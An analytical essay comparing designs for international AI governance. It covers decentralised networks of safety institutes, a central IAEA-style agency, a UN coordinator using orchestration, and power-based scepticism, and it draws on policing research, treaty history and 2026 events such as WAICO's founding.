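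Two of the departments on those lists served Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, poor and mostly black suburbs of Chicago. Phoenix had seven full-time and 13 part-time officers, and East Chicago Heights had five full-time and four part-time. Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared these two forces with the Chicago police in similar black neighbourhoods of the city and found that the small forces performed at least as well, although Chicago was spending 14 times as much per resident.

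Two suburbs are a small sample, but the later study covered 80 metropolitan areas, drawn at random from the 200 that lay within a single state and had fewer than 1.5 million people. Between June 1974 and May 1975, the researchers interviewed officials, sent questionnaires and checked documents for 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. The number of such agencies in each area ranged from two to 91. Elinor Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker reported in *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977) that agencies patrolling the same area usually divided it by time of day, type of road or type of client. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own boundaries.

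Small departments also put more of their officers on the street. At 10 p.m., the median municipal department with five to ten officers had fewer than 2,400 residents for each officer on patrol. For departments with more than 150 officers, the median was over 4,200. Ostrom and her co-authors warned against reading this as proof that small forces protected people better, because nobody had yet shown what extra patrols achieved. The sample also did not include the largest metropolitan areas.

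Police radio communications and laboratory analysis benefited from scale. But for services that officers delivered directly to the public, Ostrom later reported that metropolitan areas with many separate agencies got more output for their resources. Most agencies already got their chemical analysis, recruit training and pre-trial detention from outside providers. Ostrom (2010), in *Organizational economics*, complained that many reformers still treated all police services alike.

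Testing the most advanced models is like police laboratory work. It takes expensive equipment, rare skills and tight security, and a few laboratories could do it for many countries. Checking how a hospital's chatbot performs with local patients is more like patrol. The police evidence therefore supports a mixed system, with a few laboratories for advanced models and many local evaluators. Komaitis similarly accepts that not every country needs such a laboratory. McGinnis (2014), in *Reflections on Fifty Papers from the Ostrom Workshop*, also rejects the idea that the Ostroms' school always preferred small-scale governance, since some problems need national or international policies.

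The analogy is weaker on legal authority. State and federal law held the agencies together, and 41 of the 50 states had passed legislation that explicitly let officers chase suspects across state lines. No legislature can give an AI institute similar rights over a developer in another country.

Higher levels of government could also get in the way. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) notes that later research found community policing generally ineffective once it was widespread, and attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local agencies. Phoenix and East Chicago Heights had a similar problem decades earlier. When their police chiefs applied for outside money, the only substantial grants open to them were for planning a merger with their neighbours. They asked the Illinois law enforcement commission to let them study sharing records,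 purchasing and laboratory work with each other instead, but it refused because the two towns were seven miles apart.

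## The case for one central body

Mutual recognition is safe only among institutes that are about equally strict, and no member of a network can force another to be strict. Advocates of a central body start from this weakness. For some risks, everyone is only as safe as the least careful jurisdiction, because once a dangerous model is loose, it hardly matters which country let it out. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that misuse of powerful systems and loss of control over them can cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its own citizens unless others cooperate.

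Suppose ten countries screen new models, and nine of them stop 95% of the dangerous ones while the tenth stops half. If dangerous models come equally from all ten, the countries together stop 90.5%. If developers who expect their models to be stopped move to the tenth country, the figure drops to 50%, and the other nine can't raise it by tightening their own tests. A rule that brought the tenth country up to 80% would help more than any improvement in the rest. But this argument only covers harm that crosses borders. A hospital chatbot that misunderstands patients in one language mostly hurts people in the country that uses it.

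Duplication also wastes skilled people. If every institute needs its own team for the most advanced models, they all compete for the same few engineers. Komaitis objected that a new institution would not create more testers, but a central body could at least pool the existing ones. It would have to keep some duplication on purpose, because laboratories that work differently can catch problems that others miss.

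A central body could settle disagreements between specialist institutions. If the laboratory in the hypothetical case thinks a model is dangerous and the scientific panel is unsure, the developer can keep selling it while they argue, so delay favours release unless the law suspends sales. A central body could also assess the combined effects of three products that each pass a separate body's test.

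### What older treaties suggest

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and security treaties to examine six considerations. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. One global institution might cover only the riskiest uses of AI, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or only the large computers that developers need.

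They see political power as a reason to centralise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace the most harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the Protocol worked against the climate treaties even as it succeeded in protecting the ozone layer. No one had the authority to resolve the conflict, because states that make an environmental agreement need not defer to the UN Environment Programme when their agreement overlaps with another. The parties did not address the conflict until they agreed an amendment in Kigali nearly thirty years later.

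Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally offer every other member the trade terms they offer any one of them, and this principle became the basis of world trade. The WTO grew so powerful that the negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of a clash. Cihon and colleagues count this "chilling" effect as a sign of strength, which it is, but it also harmed environmental policy. An equally strong AI body might deter other institutions from making useful rules on privacy or labour. The WTO was also easier to disable than its reputation suggested. In December 2019, its appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

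Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings, reports and secretariat, have produced "treaty congestion". Rich states can send staff to every meeting, but poor states and campaign groups have to choose which to attend. AI has a similar problem. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The dialogue was open to every country and reached governments that smaller forums had missed.

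Slowness is an argument against a central body. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiations over new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

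Another worry about a central body is that lobbyists would need to win over only one institution. The World Health Organization, for example, faced accusations of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. But powerful lobbies can afford to send people to every forum, so having many bodies offers little protection.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralised system fails only if all its parts fail at once. This holds when the parts can replace each other. Suppose that each of five bodies has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing at its task. If any one of them can do the whole job, all five fail together only one time in 100,000. If each performs one step in a chain, from testing to enforcement, the chain fails 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single, equally reliable body. A network of specialists is largely a chain, so having many bodies protects it much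 less than this argument implies, unless several of them can perform each step.

Every treaty also has to trade wide membership against strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement expected opposition in the US Senate, so they settled for pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the president could accept without the Senate's approval, but the United States left anyway. Cihon and colleagues think this dilemma favours decentralisation, because a reluctant power may accept one narrow agreement when it would refuse a package. Some scholars say a US-led partnership of Asian and Pacific countries had this effect, because it won voluntary climate commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. The states that lead in AI have resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare, so one proposal would divide the control of military AI into separate treaties on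 testing, liability and use.

Forum shopping could help either side. Rich countries resisted UN trade talks on intellectual property by moving the subject to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. When talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners helped start another, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. Leading AI companies have also been selective, sending representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but apparently not giving UN meetings the same priority.

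A central body makes contradictory mandates less likely, but separate organisations sometimes coordinate their policies by themselves. Several have tried to reduce greenhouse gases in their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference, and scattered trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO. That took decades, with a good deal of inaction. AI policy may need to be coordinated faster and more closely, because a rule on computing power or data would affect nearly every use of the technology.

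Two considerations favour centralisation, two oppose it and two depend on design. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a bad one, once locked in, might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they wanted someone to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, and whether they coordinated and filled gaps without being told to. They drew their cases from a handful of famous regimes. Most of these are run by states for states, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

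### An atomic agency for AI

Most proposals for a central body refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the accounts, take samples, and fit seals and cameras. If the figures don't add up, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone itself.

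An AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would probably begin with a register of large data centres and the models trained in them. If a model exceeded some threshold of computing power or ability, the agency's staff would inspect the developer's security and test the model before release. The version that OpenAI's founders outlined in 2023 could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system, which goes further than the IAEA does. A single organisation would then set the threshold, run the tests and order the safeguards.

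The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on what inspectors would count. Enriched uranium is heavy, scarce and hard to make, and removing some leaves a gap in the stock, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them and leave the original intact. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thought an atomic-style agency for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Advanced chips are the nearest thing to uranium, because they are physical objects from a concentrated industry. An agency could count them while a developer trains a model, but that would do little to help it trace copies of the model later. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they have no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is.

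The comparison with the IAEA also fails because the agency's full inspections apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI agency would have to begin with the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States and China.

States joined the nuclear system partly because they got something in return. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology as well as policing it, and *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility that AI will need a similar dual mandate. Such a bargain could attract countries that have no advanced developers to inspect. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. A bargain based on sharing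 chips would offer much less to the countries that already have them.

Even the IAEA, the original model, loses access when a government resists or a conflict makes inspection impossible. In September 2026, its head, Rafael Grossi, told its annual conference that it had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, inspectors had verified nothing on site there for more than six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that Grossi also opposed global control of AI in an interview that July.

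Others who have run international institutions are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Üzümcü once headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which may be a better precedent than the IAEA. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and its treaty bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. But an outright ban would be harder for AI than for nerve gas, because governments want people to use the same models that worry them.

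### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. It is barely a page long and has three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. UN member states should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution".

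This institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. It has no stated power to order a developer to stop. "Enable verification" could mean employing its own inspectors or just agreeing on a method for national ones. The call does not define the thresholds, specify who would measure them or require states to act after meeting. A body like this could supply the common minimum that the weakest-link argument requires, but only if its members enforced that minimum at home.

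Leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or Britain.

Guterres made his own appeal two months later at the Barbados summit, asking member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford to carry out these measures. Guterres said the UN, the only body that represents the whole world, had the legitimacy to lead.

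He had earlier supported an agency like the IAEA, but a framework does not require one. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of the three has a single world regulator. A UN agency writes aviation standards, but national authorities certify aircraft. National or regional agencies approve medicines. IAEA inspectors look for diverted nuclear material, while national regulators license reactors. His examples are better evidence for common standards with national enforcement than for one body that does everything.

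A year is very short compared with the Kyoto or Uruguay Round negotiations, though governments could agree on a non-binding framework much faster than on a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold them to the deadline.

### Joining, and changing the design later

Many governments may prefer to stay outside a central body. *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals based on decades-old organisations can underestimate how much the world has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules and institutions, and US policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. In September 2026, President Trump gathered leading AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports. A US government that has just chosen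 self-regulation at home is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

A central body could have final authority over a few dangers while testing and research stay where they are. Even governments that want more cooperation may doubt that one organisation can manage every risk. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". This is a good argument against abolishing the other bodies, but a weaker one against giving a central body this limited role.

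Mistakes in the design would be harder to correct. Cihon and colleagues point to the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its membership and rule-making procedures in the 1990s. If the founders of an AI body fixed the threshold in its treaty, changing it might require every member's consent. If the body failed in public, governments might distrust the next proposal, however good. If it survived without achieving much, they would have an excuse not to build anything better. Founders can reduce the danger with expiry dates, scheduled renegotiation, and a structure that lets members add or replace one part at a time, but each safeguard also gives a reluctant state another chance to weaken the rules.

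Under the weakest-link argument, therefore, a central body needs both strict rules and the membership of every country that matters, but the breadth and depth dilemma suggests that it will get only one of the two. Supporters of a central body can answer that few countries can build the most advanced models. Guterres described the ability to turn AI into weapons as concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. A strict agreement among those few countries could cover much of the danger without waiting for nearly 200 governments, although it would cover less each time a developer elsewhere caught up.

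## The case for many bodies with a coordinator

People who hold the middle view think a world regulator is out of reach, but doubt that separate institutions will coordinate on their own. They would give the job of coordinating to an existing body or a small new office. Even if the leading AI powers signed a strict agreement, someone would have to connect it to the work of testers, standards bodies and regulators elsewhere.

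### Strengthening a weak regime complex

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the existing arrangement a weak regime complex. Some institutions are connected, as when the G7 drew on the OECD's work for the Hiroshima process, but most work alone. This often does no harm. For example, diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have little reason to consult the engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses.

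Overlap between organisations does more harm when the principles they write are vague enough for any government to accept. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but according to Roberts and colleagues, the EU applies that principle by banning facial recognition technologies, while China, in the name of social stability, permits software that recognises ethnicity.

Roberts and colleagues see two obstacles to stronger international governance of AI. First, no authority stands above states, so governments can't be sure that others will keep an agreement, and they are especially wary with a technology that promises military and economic advantage. Second, international institutions work badly because they have more members than their founders planned for, harder problems to solve and overlapping mandates. Both obstacles would hinder a new central body, and adding several specialist bodies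 would divide authority further. Roberts and colleagues would therefore start with the existing institutions, by aligning their targets, sharing information better, and creating partnerships and ways to resolve conflicts.

Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed, the emphasis moved from a single central agreement to action by many governments, cities and companies, which all drew on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The evidence that this worked is limited. Roberts and colleagues cite research finding that the boldest climate pledges were also the most credible, but even a credible pledge may not be kept. They also concede that the IPCC grew out of decades of scientific cooperation, which AI lacks, and that states compete harder over AI.

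An expert body would set the common goals. Roberts and colleagues would have preferred a UN body but doubted that states would create one. Britain had set up its AI safety institute without consulting other states, which received it coolly. That left the OECD as a stopgap, since it already produces the indicators and rankings that governments use to compare themselves. Some states might ignore a mainly European organisation, so the G20 would commission the work, as it had done with parts of international tax policy. But the OECD would advise only on AI's economic and social effects, so in the hypothetical case the laboratory's finding about industrial control software would need a different coordinator.

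Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also expected many institutions, but without a "high-level conductor". They saw this as a drawback because it leaves gaps, duplicates work and makes governments harder to hold to account. Some aims also conflict. Spreading access to AI helps poorer countries but can also help people who want to misuse it, and a body responsible only for spreading access or only for preventing misuse has little reason to weigh the other aim.

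Klein and Patrick suggested a clearinghouse instead of a coordinator. Governments would have to report their AI rules to it, much as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) report their subsidies. They also suggested peer review, as in the UN Human Rights Council, where countries assess each other's records. Both might work between governments with different values. Governments might not comply with the reporting requirement, though, since many WTO members report their subsidies late or not at all.

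### Orchestration

A coordinator without authority has to work through other organisations. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl explain how in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). In their model, an orchestrator wants to change the behaviour of a target, such as a company or a government, but lacks the power or the means to do so directly. It therefore supports an intermediary that has similar aims and better access to the target.

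The intermediary takes part voluntarily and can leave. In delegation, by contrast, an organisation hands some of its authority to an agent and keeps control over how the agent uses it. One voluntary intermediary was the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body that writes standards for companies' environmental and social reports. The UN Environment Programme supported it but could not have ordered any company to publish such a report.

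In the hypothetical case, the developer is the target, and the laboratory, the standards body and the scientific panel are possible intermediaries. The coordinator could convene them to work out how the laboratory's success rate relates to the standards body's threshold. It could endorse laboratories that report their test conditions in full, to give regulators elsewhere a reason to trust them. It could fund a test that nobody else has paid for, such as a test of how several products work together. It could also review each body's results and publish a comparison.

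Abbott and his co-authors mainly explain when organisations choose to orchestrate. They expect an organisation to do so when it lacks the capacity to govern directly, suitable intermediaries exist, and it is the natural focal point in its field. Disagreement among its member states also makes orchestration more likely, since they won't agree to give the organisation stronger powers.

Orchestration also requires the coordinator's help to be worth more to the intermediary than what it loses, on balance, by cooperating. In an invented example, adopting a common format for test results places a burden of 5 units on a laboratory and brings it benefits worth 3. The laboratory will refuse, but a grant or endorsement worth another 3 would change its mind. If a developer expects to lose 500 by delaying a release, an extra 3 makes no difference. Orchestration therefore suits shared formats and joint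 tests much better than limits on what companies may sell, unless the intermediary has its own power over the company.

AI meets these conditions unevenly. There are plenty of standards bodies, but few independent laboratories can test the most advanced models, and those usually need the developer's permission. There is also no obvious focal point. Roberts and colleagues list four international organisations that write AI standards, and companies can choose among them. The UN, the OECD and the G7 could all claim to be the coordinator, and if each of them tried, they would need to coordinate with one another.

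### What the UN proposed and what states accepted

The most detailed plan for a coordinator came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom Guterres appointed in 2023. For its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 members had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. It also found that the number of AI standards from the main international bodies had grown from three in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, although terms such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definition.

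The Advisory Body made seven proposals, with a small AI office in the UN Secretariat as the "glue" between them. The office would report to the Secretary-General, borrow some of its staff from UN agencies and work with outside organisations such as the OECD. One of its first subjects would be how different jurisdictions set risk thresholds. The Advisory Body did not ask for powers to monitor, verify or enforce, because nobody had yet made the case for them and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

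States took up parts of the plan in the Global Digital Compact, which they agreed in the same month, September 2024. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the compact's provisions on AI. The UN General Assembly added the details of the panel and the dialogue in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The table leaves out the seventh proposal, a framework for AI training data, which had less to do with coordination.

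| What the Advisory Body proposed | What states agreed to |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report and quarterly digests | The panel, with an annual report and optional briefs |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year, for up to two days |
| An exchange where standards bodies would agree on definitions and find gaps | A call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| A network of centres to build expertise | General support for partnerships and training |
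| A global fund for computing power, data and tools | A request for voluntary financing options |
| An AI office in the Secretariat | A proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work |

States most readily accepted new forums for discussion. Most of the proposals that needed money or changed how other organisations worked became requests and encouragement. Even the panel and the dialogue had to rely on donations and the Secretariat's "existing resources and mandates". The Assembly may reconsider the panel and the dialogue in the session that begins in September 2027. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on these terms without a vote.

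The new office opened in January 2025 as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN ODET's *Who we are* describes it as the UN system's focal point for digital issues, so AI is only part of its work. Its tasks include advising senior UN leaders and strengthening coordination across the UN system, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. That coordination leaves out many of the specialist bodies, because the national AI safety institutes, the European AI Office and the OECD are outside the UN.

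### Anchors and hooks

A coordinator also needs to know what it is coordinating. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes three tools for finding this out, drawn from a draft report called "Decoding AI Governance". The first, a "stack", sorts governance documents by how abstract they are, and it grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The second, a "map", sorts them by theme, such as safety or transparency. The third traces the links between "anchors", which are documents that give others a foundation, and "hooks", which are documents that build on an anchor in another layer or theme.

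The same document can be both an anchor and a hook. Companies use the Hiroshima reporting framework to report on the G7 code of conduct. The framework is an anchor for documents on identifying and managing risks, which can build on its questions instead of inventing new ones. It is a hook where it connects to the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act, because there the company's voluntary report builds on the law.

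Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Act requires a developer to document ten points and the developer's Hiroshima report already covers six. With a map of the links, the developer could reuse six answers and write four new ones, and European officials would know which four the voluntary report didn't cover. But the links have no legal force. The developer chose whether to file the Hiroshima report and how much to say in it, so officials could still demand evidence for the six reused answers.

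The draft report's central claim is that AI governance can stay coherent if its documents connect well, even if its rules never become identical. Cameron Kerry, a co-author, argued for a distributed network in 2025, but his proposal made nobody responsible for comparing the network's results. Mapping fills part of that gap without creating an authority.

Experts and officials who discussed the draft in April 2026 warned of "anchor inflation", in which too many documents are treated as anchors and each becomes less useful for organising the rest. They also noted that the landscape can shift within a week, so somebody has to keep the map up to date, and that institutions change roles, as when a safety institute moves from studying future risks towards enforcement. One participant wanted to keep "interoperability" for systems that exchange information and use "compatibility" for laws that differ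 but can coexist, because officials might otherwise present a political choice as a technical necessity.

A map of documents also can't show whether anyone acts on the links between them. If a national standard cites the Hiroshima framework but regulators never read the companies' reports, the citation has no practical effect.

### How much authority a coordinator needs

A coordinator without authority is easy to ignore. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but they faced no consequences if they didn't work with the organisation to put its policy tools into practice. Roberts and colleagues reported that fewer than a quarter had since done so.

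The most important country, the United States, may refuse to take part. Guterres called for stronger global coordination of AI risks at the General Assembly in September 2026. At the same meeting, President Trump said his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His government might object even to a duty to report to a coordinator that controlled nothing.

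Giving the coordinator power over developers or national regulators would turn it into a central body, with the slow negotiations and the risk of a bad design that is hard to change. Supporters of the middle view want something in between, and their best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty, but it sets standards, assesses countries' laws and lists the countries that fall short. Banks then tend to do less business with those countries. Klein and Patrick suggest rating countries' AI rules in a similar way, to discourage companies from investing where standards are low.

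The incentives might work in reverse for AI. Banks avoid a listed country because dealing with it is risky and can get them into trouble with their own regulators, but an AI developer looking for lenient rules could use such a list to choose where to go. The ratings would discourage this only if large markets refused models from low-rated countries, much as states are expected to close their airspace to airlines that break international aviation rules. The coordinator's authority would then depend on whoever controls those markets.

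Supporters differ on the minimum powers a coordinator needs. The Advisory Body's office could convene, advise and share information. Klein and Patrick would also require governments to report their rules. Roberts and colleagues want an expert body to set common goals and want institutions to agree on who does what. None of these proposals gives the coordinator a right to see test results or to receive an answer when it finds a gap. Without such a right, it might never learn that three products that each passed a separate test are dangerous in combination.

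The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, can't give orders, but authorities that receive its recommendations must act on them or explain why they have not. An AI coordinator with the same power, access to test results and a small budget of its own would be much harder to ignore than one without them. But the duty to explain comes from EU law, and no comparable law binds the states and companies that lead in AI.

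The Advisory Body accepted that a light office might not be enough for long. It thought states might need an agency with verification and enforcement powers if developers were about to build AI systems that nobody could control, or if systems showed signs of superintelligence. It also warned that states might respond too late if they waited for the threat to appear. But the office it proposed could not have required developers to hand over evidence that either situation was near.

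## The view that power matters more than design

However the proposed UN office was organised, only somebody with power over developers could have given it a right to their evidence. Sceptics about institutional design start from this problem and ask who controls the models, chips, money and markets, and why those people would build any of the networks, agencies or coordinators that scholars recommend.

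### Maas's case for design

Matthijs Maas, who worked with Cihon and Kemp on a 2020 comparison of treaty regimes, argues at length in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) that design matters. Chesterman reviews the book sympathetically in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) but disagrees with it.

Maas rejects the claims that AI's future is too speculative to plan for or too inevitable to change, which are common excuses for doing nothing. Research on earlier technologies can help governments decide whom a rule should cover, such as the developer of a model or the businesses and people who use it. It can also help them decide when to act, since governments can impose rules easily early on, when they know little, but find change harder if they wait to learn more.

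Most uses of AI already fall under some country's law, so Maas expects gaps in the rules more than a collapse of the legal order. Maritime law, for example, long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. Regime complexes have advantages too, because overlapping institutions can experiment, learn from one another and make room for states with different values.

Maas proposes that governments regulate what AI systems can do rather than the techniques behind them, which often have both harmless and harmful uses. Small groups of like-minded experts have sometimes settled on an arms control norm that later became the basis for a wider agreement, and the same might happen with AI. The book gives governments a set of options and a way to judge whether a regime is effective, resilient and coherent. Maas deliberately offers no blueprint, because a regime's goals may change along with the technology.

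### Who would build it

Chesterman found the word "we" more than 400 times in the book. Explaining why "we" need global governance of AI does not explain why the people able to create it would do so. A small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

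Chesterman thinks states still have some power. American export controls have limited other countries' access to advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of some closed models' weights, the files needed to run them. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips. By mid-2026, fears about cybersecurity had led the same administration to provide for voluntary government checks of advanced models before release, with a classified benchmarking process. American policy had changed direction twice in 18 months, and no new international institution played a part in either change.

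Companies can also set terms for governments. Early in 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, clashed publicly with the US Department of Defense after Anthropic's chief executive asked that the military not use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body, also cites its 2024 count, in which the G7 members had joined all seven leading AI initiatives and 118 other countries had joined none. The count is good evidence that most of the world had no part in writing the rules, but it is poor evidence about power, because Italy is in the G7 and China, which has far more influence over AI, is not.

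According to Chesterman, major changes in world order need a crisis, though he acknowledges the Montreal Protocol as an exception. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But governments acting in a hurry after a disaster will probably use a design that already exists, which is a reason to work on designs now.

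Power and design are also harder to separate than the sceptics suggest. The United States could disable the World Trade Organization's appeals body because the rules let one member block new judges. Under a different rule, the same economy and army would have given it much less leverage over the body. Chesterman's essay does not compare cases with similar power but different designs, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

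### A rival organisation in Shanghai

Rival governments can build rival institutions. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, just before governments signed its founding agreement, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI institutions and instruments. They scored how strongly each one emphasised certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

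orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

An institution concerned only with rights and safety would score −2, and one concerned only with the other three principles would score +3. Guey and colleagues also rated breadth of membership from 0 for a club to 1 for a body open to every state. A third scale measured formal structure, with one point each for a secretariat, a budget, a published charter, decision-making rules and a clear list of members. The table shows seven of the 15 cases.

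| Institution or instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| AI statement by BRICS, a group of emerging economies | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
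| The Network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| The EU's AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first organisation to combine membership open to any state, no test of shared values and a focus on development. None of the eight Western-led cases puts development at the centre. A poor country that wants computing power and trained staff may therefore prefer joining WAICO in Shanghai to joining a group whose members mostly discuss risk.

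The gap that WAICO would fill is narrower than it appears on the index. Because the formula adds three principles and subtracts two, a document that gives full weight to all five scores +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to everyone, scores +1, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues had not tested whether other coders would assign the same scores. They also based WAICO's score on a founding statement, and such statements are usually broader and vaguer than the negotiated legal texts used for some of the other scores.

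Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, the state broadcaster CCTV reported. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua, but officials were still working to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported.

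WAICO would probably score about 3 for formal structure today, not counting any secretariat or budget, because its agreement covers decision-making and membership. Guey and colleagues predicted that it would attract mainly developing countries, set no political condition for entry and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. The members named so far mostly fit that prediction, although Brazil belongs to both bodies.

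The plans for the new organisation, WAICO, include few rules. Xinhua described three lines of work, none of which resembles testing or enforcement: training and joint research, matching countries' needs with what others can supply, and support for the UN's role. It added that membership would not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become a place where developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums.

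China would then influence the members mainly through what it provides. At the launch, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, and officials who take Chinese courses in evaluating AI may well use Chinese methods when they return home. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

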